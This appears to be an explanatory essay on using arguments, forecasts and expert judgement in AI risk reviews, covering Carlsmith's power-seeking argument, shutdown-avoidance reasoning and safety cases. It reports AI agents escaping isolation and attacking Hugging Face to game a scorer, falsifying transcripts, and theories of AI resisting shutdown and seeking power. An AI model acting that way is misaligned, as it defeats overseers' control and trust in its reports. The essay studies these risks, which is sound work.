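# Using theoretical arguments, forecasts and expert judgement in AI risk assessments

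## What evidence reviews were built for, and what AI risk evidence looks like

An AI risk assessment is a judgement about how likely AI systems are to cause harm, how large the harm would be, and what would reduce it. Governments, AI companies and independent researchers produce these assessments. Some of the harms, such as scams written with a chatbot, have already happened and left records. Others have not, such as an epidemic engineered with a chatbot's help or an AI system that nobody can switch off. For these, assessors rely on theoretical arguments about how advanced AI would behave, forecasts, and experts' probability estimates.

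Medicine has well-developed methods for deciding how far to trust a body of evidence, which makes it a natural source of rules for AI risk assessment. But those methods were developed around clinical trials, and the details of how they work make them hard to apply to AI.

### How a systematic review works

In a systematic review, reviewers find, appraise and combine all the studies on a question, using a method they fix in advance. Cochrane, an organisation that publishes such reviews to inform health decisions, sets out the procedure in a handbook. Its opening chapter, *Starting a review* (Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins, 2024), limits the aim to collating "all the empirical evidence" that meets criteria chosen beforehand.

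The question usually specifies a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome (PICO). For example, does a certain drug reduce deaths within a year, compared with a placebo, in adults who have had a heart attack? The reviewers write a protocol before they look at results, because someone who already knows which trials came out well can unintentionally choose criteria that favour those trials. They search for every eligible study in any language, published or not, since researchers may never publish a disappointing trial. They then assess each study's risk of bias. For randomised trials, Cochrane requires reviewers to use a standard tool to check how the researchers allocated people to groups, who knew the group assignments, and how the researchers collected, analysed and reported the data.

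Then comes the arithmetic. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, define a meta-analysis as the statistical combination of results from two or more separate studies. Most versions are a weighted average, and a very common one weights each study by the inverse of its variance:

pooled effect = Σ (Yᵢ / SEᵢ²) ÷ Σ (1 / SEᵢ²)

Here Yᵢ is the effect that study i found and SEᵢ is its standard error, roughly how much the result would vary if researchers repeated the study with a new sample of the same size.

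Take two invented trials of the heart drug. The small one finds a risk ratio of 0.50 (half as many deaths with the drug as without) and the large one finds 0.80. Analysts typically put ratios on a logarithmic scale, as Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, note, so the two effects become −0.693 and −0.223. Suppose the standard errors are 0.40 and 0.20. The weights are then 1/0.16 = 6.25 and 1/0.04 = 25, and the large trial counts four times as much as the small one. The weighted average is −0.317, which converts back to a risk ratio of 0.73. Its standard error is 1/√31.25, or about 0.18, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.51 to 1.03. (This version assumes that both trials estimate the same underlying effect. "Random-effects" versions let the true effect vary between studies.)

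Last, the reviewers rate how certain the whole body of evidence is, usually with GRADE, the most widely used scheme for this in health research. *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) lists its four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from non-randomised studies starts at low. Reviewers then mark the evidence down for any of five faults: risk of bias, inconsistency between studies, indirectness (the studies looked at somewhat different people, treatments or outcomes from those in the review question), imprecision, and publication bias. They would mark down the evidence on the invented drug for imprecision, because its interval crosses 1, the point of no effect.

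Even this step takes some judgement about values. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, which found 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. Reviewers who think 10 fewer deaths per 1,000 is the smallest difference worth having should lower their rating of the evidence, because the interval includes smaller effects, but reviewers who would accept 5 should not.

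Even in medicine, the procedure works less well when the outcome is rare. According to Deeks and colleagues, a study in which nobody has the event contributes nothing to a pooled risk ratio. The handbook's example of a finished GRADE table covers nine trials of compression stockings on long flights, with 2,821 passengers. No passenger developed a clot with symptoms, had a pulmonary embolism or died, so the relative effect for each of those outcomes is "not estimable". The zeros are still informative because the number of passengers is known. A common rule of thumb (three divided by the number of people) puts the risk at no more than about 1 in 1,000. The absence of AI catastrophes so far can't be turned into a similar estimate, because nobody can say how many independent chances for one there have been.

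### What the evidence on AI risk consists of

The nearest thing to an official synthesis for AI is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. They call the evidence base uneven. There is robust empirical evidence of harms from AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities. For other risks, especially those that future capabilities may bring, the evidence consists of modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. The 2026 edition also includes forecasts and scenarios of what AI will be able to do by 2030.

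Bengio and colleagues wrote the document to help policymakers deal with what they call the evidence dilemma. AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act early risk entrenching measures that do not work or that do damage, but waiting for conclusive evidence risks leaving people exposed to serious harm.

In that dilemma, a review method that yields "not estimable" until enough events have accumulated favours waiting in practice. Low certainty under GRADE does not rule out acting, and guideline panels issue recommendations on very uncertain evidence when patients need treatment now. But the panels then have to decide on other grounds, and for the largest AI risks those other grounds are most of what is available.

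### One real trial

Researchers can run trials on parts of the problem. One worry is that language models might let people without laboratory training make dangerous viruses. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested part of this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged success did not know which group each participant was in.

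The primary endpoint was completion of the three core tasks. Four people in the language-model group completed them (5.2%), against five in the internet group (6.6%), for a risk ratio of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The result is therefore consistent with help from mid-2025 models cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about 2.6.

The secondary results, however, tended to favour the language-model group. In cell culture, 68.8% of that group succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of the usual significance threshold. The language-model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups nonetheless named YouTube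 as the most helpful resource.

Trial evidence like this has a comparison group, a count, and an interval that anyone can recompute. The standard error of the log risk ratio is about 0.65 by the usual approximation, and almost all of it comes from the nine completions. In an inverse-variance meta-analysis, the trial would have a weight of about 2.4, a tenth of the weight of the larger heart trial above.

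The trial also tested a forecast from a companion study, in which subject-matter experts and practised forecasters had predicted that 27.0% of the language-model group and 12.0% of the internet group would finish. Both figures were far too high, but the ratio between them, 2.25, falls inside the trial's confidence interval. The forecasters badly misjudged how hard the work was, and the trial cannot show whether they also misjudged how much the models help. Hong and colleagues had planned for similarly high completion rates. They report that, with the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

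The study also used models that have all since had successors. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. They gained access to GPT-5 partway through, and to Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before the last session. The paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the work ended. Hong and colleagues warn that newer tools and more practised users could change the result, and they caution against reading it as a worst-case estimate. They also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

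If a reviewer used GRADE to rate this trial as evidence about the models of late 2026, it would start at high certainty. Applied to the internet group's 6.6% completion rate, the interval runs from about 5 fewer to about 11 more completions per 100 novices, and a reviewer would normally lower the rating two levels for that imprecision. The reviewer would probably lower it another level for indirectness, because the trial tested different models. That would leave the rating at very low, even though the trial was careful, blinded, pre-registered and the largest of its kind.

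### Arguments, forecasts and expert probabilities

Trials can address only some questions about AI risk. Answers to the rest have to draw on material that evidence reviews were not designed to assess. The three kinds that matter here are theoretical arguments, forecasts and expert judgement.

A theoretical (or conceptual) argument draws a conclusion about how AI systems or people will behave from a set of premises. For example, a capable system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it cannot reach the goal once it is off. A forecast is a probability or a number for something whose outcome will be known by a set date, such as how many participants will finish a trial. Here, an expert probability is a specialist's estimate of a quantity that nobody has measured and perhaps nobody will, such as the chance that a novice with AI help would get past a particular step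 in making a weapon. Experts also make forecasts, so the difference between the last two is whether anyone will be able to check the answer.

Each runs into trouble at a different point in the review.

Forecasts fit the PICO format (population, intervention, comparison, outcome) better than the argument about switching off, which has no population and no comparison group. The companion forecast to the novice trial had all four parts because the forecasters were predicting a trial. A bare "10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century" has at most an outcome and a deadline. Even the outcome is missing until catastrophe is defined by how many deaths or how much damage it involves.

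When a reviewer searches the medical literature, each paper that reports a new trial adds a new sample of patients. Ten papers that repeat the same argument still contain only one argument, so counting them measures how popular it is. With expert probabilities, the analyst creates the data by choosing whom to ask, and the experts who agree to answer are not a random sample of any population.

**Risk of bias.** Cochrane's risk-of-bias tool checks features of a trial such as how participants were allocated to groups and whether outcome assessors were blinded. Arguments don't have these features. They fail because a premise is false or a word changes meaning between steps, and the tool doesn't check for either. Forecasters and experts make other kinds of errors, such as anchoring on the first number they hear.

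**Pooling.** An argument has neither an estimate (Y) nor a standard error (SE), so the formula cannot be applied to it. Forecasts and expert probabilities do provide a Y, which makes them more dangerous to pool, because an analyst can easily produce a misleading standard error for them. If 100 experts give probabilities with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the standard error of their mean is 1 point. Surveying 300 more with the same spread of answers would reduce it to half a point, even if nobody had learned anything new about AI. The standard error measures how precisely the analyst knows the average opinion of such experts, who may all have read the same few papers. Using each expert's own stated range as the variance is no better, because inverse-variance weighting would give the most weight to the most confident experts.

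GRADE has starting levels of certainty for trials and non-randomised studies, and separate guidance for results from models, but no starting level for arguments. If a reviewer rated every argument and every expert estimate "very low", careful and careless arguments would get the same rating, which would be of little use to anyone choosing between them.

Reviewers can instead treat each kind as its own evidence stream and appraise it by rules suited to it before combining it with anything else.

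### Is expert opinion evidence at all?

Medical guideline writers have argued about expert judgement for decades. In 1979 a Canadian task force on health check-ups ranked expert opinion as the lowest level of evidence, and some rankings still do. *Distinguishing opinion from evidence in guidelines* (Schünemann, Zhang and Oxman, 2019) argues that expert opinion should not be ranked as evidence. A surgeon who says that an operation for prostate cancer works is giving an opinion. The panel writing the guideline needs her evidence, for example that she operated on 100 men with the disease and none of them died of it.

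They propose that panels use experts' observations only where research evidence is missing or inadequate, collecting them on structured forms and appraising them like a series of case reports. They tried this for a guideline on a rare clotting disorder. Specialists wrote down how many patients they had seen and how large an effect the treatments had, and the panel gave this evidence a very low rating.

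In practice, 448 of the 1,465 recommendations (30%) in 32 infectious-disease guidelines that allowed expert opinion rested on it or on an evidence level that included it, according to *Utilization of expert opinion in infectious diseases clinical guidelines*. *Defining expert opinion in clinical guidelines*, a study of 98 scientific societies, treats structured expert observations as a form of expert opinion rather than a separate category. It cites an objection from Djulbegovic and colleagues that somebody always has to interpret evidence. That objection seems right, but it does not change the practical advice to find out what a judgement rests on before giving it any weight.

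This advice is very useful for AI risk. If ten researchers on a panel say that language models help novices in the laboratory, but all ten are relying on the same trial, the panel has only one observation. Asking each researcher for the basis of their opinion quickly reveals this.

Separating an expert's observations from her opinion helps much less when there are few observations. The surgeon's 100 patients are similar to the next patient, so the panel can count their outcomes and see how far they support her opinion. A researcher who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% has never observed one. She reached that figure by reasoning from test results, some incidents and the history of other technologies. If the panel removes her reasoning, the remaining evidence does not imply any particular probability of catastrophe. If it keeps the reasoning, it is weighing opinion again. Schünemann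 and colleagues had rare diseases in mind, and their method needs at least a few cases. When there are none, a reviewer has to judge whether the researcher's reasoning is sound and whether her estimates have been accurate on questions that could be checked.

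## Reviewing a theoretical argument premise by premise

To judge whether an argument is sound, a reviewer first needs it in a form that other people can check. Arguments about AI rarely come in that form, because they are spread over books, papers, talks and blog posts, and different versions leave out different steps. So the reviewer collects the versions and writes out the premises one by one.

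Take the earlier example, the argument that a capable AI system has a reason to avoid being switched off. Written out, it looks something like this:

1. The system has a goal and makes plans to reach it.
2. If someone switches the system off, it is less likely to reach the goal.
3. The system's model of the world represents this fact.
4. The system takes whatever available steps make the goal more likely.
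5. Therefore, the system will try to avoid being switched off whenever it can.

Premise 4 was missing from the short version, and it is the easiest one to doubt. Without it, the conclusion was only that the system has a reason to avoid being switched off, and people often have reasons they never act on. Concluding that the system will act on its reason requires premise 4 and some evidence for it.

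The reviewer checks the inference before the premises, because evidence for the premises doesn't help if the conclusion doesn't follow from them. The reviewer then records each objection against the premise or step it attacks. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) calls objections "defeaters" and classifies them by target. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a test in which AI agents let their operators switch them off. An undermining defeater attacks the quality of the evidence. For example, a system may have resisted shutdown only because its instructions told it to finish at any cost. An undercutting defeater attacks the link between evidence and claim. For example, a model that resists shutdown in a role-play may be imitating science fiction, in which case the result is real but has little bearing on premise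 4.

The reviewer also logs replies to objections. Authors often answer an objection by weakening a premise, for example by claiming only that the system *usually* takes such steps, and the reviewer then has to check that the conclusion still follows.

### Systematic reviews of reasons

Bioethicists have developed a systematic way to collect the reasons given in a debate. In *The Need for Systematic Reviews of Reasons*, Sofaer and Strech (2011) argued that health policymakers need reviews of ethical reasoning as inclusive and rigorous as the reviews of medical studies they already use. Their 2012 guide to writing such reviews covers the review question and eligibility criteria, the literature search, the data to extract on each reason, and the presentation of results.

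Sofaer and Strech's most distinctive rule is that a review's question must be factual. A reviewer asks which reasons authors have given for and against letting midwives refuse to take part in abortions, rather than whether midwives may refuse. *Conscientious objection to participation in abortion by midwives and nurses* takes this approach and contrasts it with an older method, from McCullough and colleagues, that asks the ethical question directly and weights each article's conclusion by the article's quality. Sofaer and Strech object that a review of the older type can mislead when the literature is incomplete or when several incompatible answers are all reasonable. It can also miss many of the reasons, because it collects only conclusions.

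According to *Did we describe what you meant?*, reviewers extract the passages where authors give reasons, note whether each reason is for or against the practice, and assign it to a more general type, such as benevolence or avoiding exploitation. A reviewer of AI arguments could list in a table the reasons researchers have given for and against the claim that AI systems will resist being switched off, with a column for the premise each reason bears on. Ten papers that repeat the same argument would then fill one row with ten citations.

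A review of reasons is purely descriptive, so it lists terrible reasons alongside good ones. *Fallacious, misleading and unhelpful* (2022) argues that bioethicists should stop calling their work "systematic reviews". Sixteen of the reviews it examined did not follow a cited method. Readers may also assume from the label that someone has appraised the contents. For AI risk, a review of reasons provides a complete list of premises and objections, which assessors still have to appraise.

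### Evidence of mechanisms

Many of the premises on such a list are causal claims that a certain kind of training produces systems that behave in a certain way, and they usually come with an account of how. Philosophers of medicine have debated how much weight such accounts should get relative to statistical evidence. In 2007 Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed that establishing a causal claim in the health sciences normally requires evidence that the cause and effect are correlated and that a mechanism connects them.

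Evidence of a correlation and evidence of a mechanism each cover a weakness in the other. A correlation may come from a third factor. A mechanism may be real, but other mechanisms may cancel or reverse its effect. In the 1980s doctors gave certain drugs to people who had survived heart attacks because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which were a warning sign of sudden death. When researchers ran a large trial, patients on two of the drugs died more often than those on the placebo.

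Parkkinen and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure in *Evaluating Evidence of Mechanisms in Medicine* (2018). For a correlation, the reviewer records the size of the effect and how well the studies rule out chance, bias and confounding. For a mechanism, the reviewer records each link in the proposed chain, the evidence for that link, the gaps, any counteracting mechanisms, and whether the same chain operates in the population of interest. The reviewer then rates the claim on a scale from established through speculative to ruled out.

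AI risk researchers can often describe a mechanism but not show a correlation, because nobody can compare a hundred superhuman systems trained one way with a hundred trained another. Russo and Williamson's standard requires evidence of both, so even a good account of why a future system would resist shutdown can't establish that it would. The account can still be better or worse supported. If experiments support every step but one, the reviewer can identify the unsupported step, which is more useful than rating the whole account "very low".

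### Carlsmith's argument

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is unusually easy to review this way because it sets out its argument as six premises and gives a probability for each. The conclusion is that AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, which is roughly an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation.

The argument concerns what he calls APS systems. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. And they model, with reasonable accuracy, what gaining power over people would do for those plans. His premises are:

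1. By 2070 people will know how to build APS systems and be able to afford it (65%).
2. Developers will have strong incentives to do so (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
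5. This will scale to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. That will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Each probability is conditional on all the earlier premises. The 65% on premise 4, for example, is his estimate for a world in which people can build APS systems, want to, and find safe ones much harder to make. That lets him multiply:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

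He gave reasons for each number. On premise 3, he thought it would be very difficult to fully control a system's objectives. But he also thought that developers might remove most dangerous tendencies by selecting strongly against them in training, and that testing would expose many of the rest. On premise 4, he expected the less responsible companies to deploy first and put pressure on everyone else. He also expected smaller accidents beforehand, which might prompt a response in time.

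He didn't claim much precision. Using low and high guesses for each premise, he got totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central figure varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate was now above 10%. The note gives only the total, so it doesn't show which premises' probabilities he had changed.

Open Philanthropy invited outside reviewers to put their own numbers on the premises, and twelve of them allowed publication. Their totals run from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The median is around 3%. Later Good Judgment, a forecasting company, put the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Here are some of the answers, with the products worked out from the separate premises:

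| Premise | Carlsmith | Aschenbrenner | Tarsney | Lifland | Kokotajlo | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 25% | 55% | 65% | 77% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 80% | 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment harder | 40% | 40% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% | 40% | 90% | 90% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 5% |
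| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 98% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 0.5% | 3.5% | 30% | 44% | 0.2% |
| Stated overall figure | 5% | 0.5% | 3.5% | 30% | 65% | 1% |

Comparing the probabilities for each premise is far more useful than averaging these totals, because it shows where the reviewers disagree. Kokotajlo's product is about 84 times Aschenbrenner's. Premises 1 and 5 together account for a factor of about 15 of that, and premise 2 for almost nothing. Thorstad gave premise 1 a probability of 75%, higher than Carlsmith's, so his scepticism did not come from thinking advanced AI was far off. His total is tiny because he gave 0.1% to premise 3 and 0.5% to premise 5. Someone who wanted to narrow the gap between him and Soares would look for evidence on those two premises.

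Unlike the other premises, Premise 6 is partly a value judgement. Whether the loss of human control would be a catastrophe depends in part on what one thinks a good future is, and a record of accurate forecasts doesn't give anyone special authority on that. The gap between the superforecasters' estimate of 40% and Carlsmith's 95% may reflect different values. A reviewer should mark the premise as evaluative and report the overall probability both with and without it.

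Differences in wording probably also explain some of the spread. Carlsmith concedes that his premises are too imprecise for real forecasting. A table in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps the paper's claims onto his premises, with a warning that they are not identical. One claim is that some capable, misaligned systems will seek power to achieve their goals. This is much weaker than premise 4, which also requires deployment and a trillion dollars of damage. Evidence that establishes the claim may be far from enough to establish the premise, so reviewers have to settle the wording before they search for evidence.

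### Does multiplying premises push the answer down?

In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican presidential nominee. He gave Trump about an even chance at each and so put his overall chance at roughly 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy, and they think Carlsmith committed it. *Multiple stage fallacy* suggests that Silver went wrong partly by failing to update. When he considered the later stages, he was probably still picturing the Trump of 2015 rather than a Trump who had already won the earlier ones. People are also reluctant to give any single premise a very high probability, and the effect compounds when the probabilities are multiplied. If six premises each deserve 90%, the product is 53%, but lowering each to 80% reduces it to 26%.

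A list of required stages can also leave out other routes to the same outcome. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares agrees that the risk is at least 5% but thinks that number is much too low. In his view, survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right, so survival should be broken into stages. The choice matters a lot because this method tends to underestimate the probability of whichever outcome is broken down.

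Carlsmith anticipated most of this. He accepts that his total is a lower bound, since a power-seeking catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, and he would add a percentage point or two for that. But he points out that some outcomes do require many things to happen, and that an argument with few premises can hide how many. Multiplying the probabilities is exact if the conditional probabilities are right. As a check, he cut the argument down to three premises and got 65% × 35% × 20%, again about 5%. He also rewrote it as a list of ways to avoid catastrophe, and estimated the probability of avoiding one at about 95%.

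These checks are weak, as he admits, because he had grown used to thinking in terms of the original six. A person who knows his previous answer will tend to repeat it. A better test would randomly assign people to either the long version or the short one.

The table gives some indication of what such a test might find. Kokotajlo, who raised the multiple-stage worry himself, gave an overall figure of 65%, while his premises multiply to 44%. The superforecasters' overall median was 1%, about five times the product of their medians for the premises. Some of that second gap may be an artefact, since the median of a group's products need not equal the product of its medians, but both gaps are in the direction the critics predict. However, the objection cannot account for most of the disagreement, because even a fivefold correction would leave the superforecasters far below Soares. Reviewers can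 address the problem with little effort by asking each person to estimate the premises and, separately, the conclusion. When the two differ, the person has to work out which one to change.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Premises 3 and 4 rest on the idea that agents with very different goals would all find power useful. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence and have mostly argued for it informally. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of it in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

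Their setting is a Markov decision process: a set of states, actions that move an agent between them, and a reward for each state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects the most reward over time, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The power of a state s is, roughly, how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions R:

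POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the largest discounted reward that any policy can collect starting from s. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for being in s itself, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing with the length of the future.

An invented case shows how the proof works. A robot stands in a corridor. If it goes left, it enters a room where it is switched off permanently. If it goes right, it can choose one of three other rooms and stay there permanently. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four rooms in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the best room is on the right. So if the robot cares enough about the long run, going right is optimal for three quarters of the possible reward functions. With 99 rooms on the right, it would be optimal for 99%. Turner and colleagues generalised this, showing that when one action leads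 to a larger set of options that contains a copy of the options another action leads to, the first action is optimal for most reward functions.

Anyone can check the proof of that result, so reviewers don't need to appraise it like a forecast. Their job is to list its assumptions. The theorem covers a finite set of states that the agent can observe fully, and policies that are exactly optimal. Its claim about "most" reward functions gives every relabelling of the rewards equal weight, but developers don't choose reward functions at random. The theorem still holds if they deliberately put the highest reward on the room where the robot is off, in which case the robot goes there every time.

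Trained systems are further still from what the theorem describes. Training produces a neural network that did well on its training tasks, but the network need not be an optimal policy for anything and may not pursue the reward its developers used. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad sets out five challenges to such theorems and argues that they arise both for Turner's model and for an earlier one by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. The theorem therefore does not establish premise 4 without separate evidence about which goals training produces and how competently systems pursue them. Carlsmith tried to avoid relying on models of agents that maximise a reward or utility function, so a flaw in the theorem would not refute his argument.

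### Updating a premise after an incident

Some of the separate evidence comes from watching what AI systems do. Bayes' rule describes how much an observation should move the probability of a premise, and it is easiest to use with odds (a probability of 40% is odds of 2 to 3):

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the premise is true, divided by its probability if the premise is false. An observation that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and does not change the probability of the premise, even if the observation is alarming.

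In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using many AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though they acknowledged in their reasoning that this was outside their task. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the automatic scorer worked.

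How much the incident changes a reviewer's confidence depends on the premise. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer starts at 50% on the claim that AI agents will take steps that are seriously unauthorised when these help with a task, even though nobody asked them to. The incident is close to a direct instance of this, so the reviewer might judge it ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds would then rise from 1:1 to 10:1, a probability of about 91%.

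For Carlsmith's premise 3, that safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, the likelihood ratio should be much smaller. The agents were being tested, the test rewarded hacking, and some had no honest way to succeed, so an incident like this could easily occur even if developers later fix the problem with moderate effort. A ratio of 1.5 raises his probability for the premise from 40% to 50%, and the product of all six probabilities from 5.1% to 6.4%. A reviewer who thought the ratio was 3 would get 67% for the premise and 8.6% for the product.

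The same event can also make a premise less likely. Carlsmith gave early accidents as a reason to doubt premise 4, because people might respond to them. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal post by one of the METR report's investigators, calls the incident a major warning shot. If the incident leads to much tighter controls, a trillion-dollar disaster from deployed systems becomes less likely. The investigator's surprise reflects her earlier expectations, and it supports a premise only to the extent that someone who believed the premise would have been less surprised.

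Counting the incident 700 times would be a bad mistake. The agents shared a message board and ran on a handful of models, and one agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. Their actions are closer to one observation than to 700 independent ones, just as the opinions of ten experts who have all read the same trial are not ten independent pieces of evidence. Public reports are also selective, because evaluations in which nothing happens are rarely published. A reviewer who raises the probability of a premise after an attack should be prepared to lower it a little after each uneventful test.

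The quality of the evidence also limits the ratio. METR's conclusion about motive rests on about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. The investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents because there was so much text, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. Their data missed a small part of the activity, and agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated. In Russo and Williamson's terms, the transcripts are evidence of a mechanism, in which agents face an impossible task, look for a way around the scorer, and then carry out the attack. METR notes that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. Good evidence of a correlation would require randomly assigning possible or impossible tasks to otherwise identical agents and comparing how often each group breaks the rules.

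### Passing confidence up a safety case

The same arithmetic applies to developers who argue that a system is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, for a claim such as "deploying this system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". It forms a tree in which the main claim splits into sub-claims, which split again until the lowest ones rest directly on evidence.

Barrett and colleagues worked through part of such a tree, including the claim that the developer would take at most seven days to detect a new type of cyberattack and switch the AI system off. This claim rests on three sub-claims, including that monitoring detects every new attack within one day and that the developer takes the system offline within a day of learning that it is no longer safe. The sub-claims support the seven-day limit only if each step follows the last without delay, so the tree includes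 that as a further claim, which a critic can challenge.

Some leaf probabilities are easy to assign. If the claim is that a model scored below a certain level in a test, and the test record shows it, the probability is 1. Others are forecasts that require judgement, such as whether executives would switch off a profitable product within a day. An emergency drill gives only limited evidence about that. For leaves like this, Barrett and colleagues suggest the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds, but with copies of a language model in place of the experts. They tried it on eight possible objections to a published safety case. It gave seven of them a probability between 62% and 73% of holding up, and the eighth 19%. Repeated runs differed by only a few points, but copies of one model will tend to agree whether or not they are right, so that consistency is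 no reason to trust the numbers.

A reviewer should also ask how much the evidence raised the probability of a premise. If a claim was 90% likely before a test and 92% likely after it, the test added little support. A second piece of evidence adds most when, given the first, it would be likely if the claim were true and unlikely if it were false. Two monitoring systems that draw on different sources therefore provide stronger evidence than two that read the same feed.

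To combine the leaves, Barrett and colleagues tried two methods on a fragment with seven components. One multiplies the probabilities. The other adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 1. With 99.3% confidence in every component, they give almost the same result:

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.952

1 − 7 × 0.007 = 0.951

Having 95% confidence in a small fragment of a safety case requires 99.3% confidence in each of its parts, and a full safety case has far more parts. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could be that confident in lowest-level claims that depend on uncertain future events.

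At lower confidence the two methods give different answers because they treat dependence between the premises differently. Suppose each of the seven premises is 90% likely. Multiplying the probabilities gives 48%, which is right if the premises are independent. Adding up the doubts and subtracting the total from 100% gives 30%, the lowest value possible under any pattern of dependence. If the premises are either all true or all false together, the true figure is 90%. Anyone who reports 48% is therefore making a strong assumption about how the premises are related. Carlsmith's method avoids this assumption by making each probability conditional on the premises before it, but it requires people to reason about worlds that they find hard to imagine.

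When every component has to hold, treating positively related components as independent makes the case look weaker than it is. With backups, the same assumption understates the risk. If either of two safeguards would be enough and each fails 10% of the time, independence implies that both fail together 1% of the time. If the same overworked team runs both, the figure could be close to 10%. Barrett and colleagues mention using several diverse arguments for one claim as a possible solution to the 99.3% problem, but this works only to the extent that the arguments are diverse.

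Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed the approach that Barrett and colleagues applied, attach little significance to the absolute numbers at the top of a tree. They recommend using these numbers to compare versions of an argument and to decide where more work would help most. Practitioners are more sceptical. Researchers interviewed 19 of them about how they gain confidence in safety cases. Thirteen had negative views of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

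## Realist and mixed-methods synthesis

Premise-by-premise review needs an argument that somebody has already stated, and policy questions often lack one. For example, several AI companies have promised in writing to hold a model back if they cannot make it safe enough. A government deciding whether to rely on those promises wants to know if they change what companies do. Researchers cannot randomly assign companies to make promises, and there are too few leading companies for a statistical comparison. The available evidence consists of policy documents, company statements, news reports and theories about how firms behave under competition.

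Realist synthesis is a review method usually used to answer the question "What works for whom under what circumstances, how and why?" (Wong, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2013). The British sociologist Ray Pawson first described it in 2002, drawing on *Realistic Evaluation*, a 1997 book he wrote with Nick Tilley. The 2013 paper, *RAMESES publication standards*, lists 19 items that a published synthesis should report. A panel of 37 experts agreed on the items over three rounds.

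Realist synthesis assumes that policies have no single effect size, because they change people's circumstances and people's responses depend on the setting. Wong and colleagues cite a review of a programme that helped families move out of high-poverty neighbourhoods. One of the programme's few consistent health benefits was better mental health among women, children and adolescent girls. An average across all participants would not have shown which groups benefited.

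### The steps

Wong and Pawson had worked on a review of laws against smoking in cars that carry children, and the standards use that review to illustrate the method.

Reviewers begin with a programme theory, an account of how a policy is supposed to produce its effect. To draft one, the smoking team read quickly across public health law, from gun amnesties to food labelling, and noted where laws had run into difficulties. They then listed threats to a ban, including a misdiagnosed problem, weak public support, organised opposition and poor enforcement.

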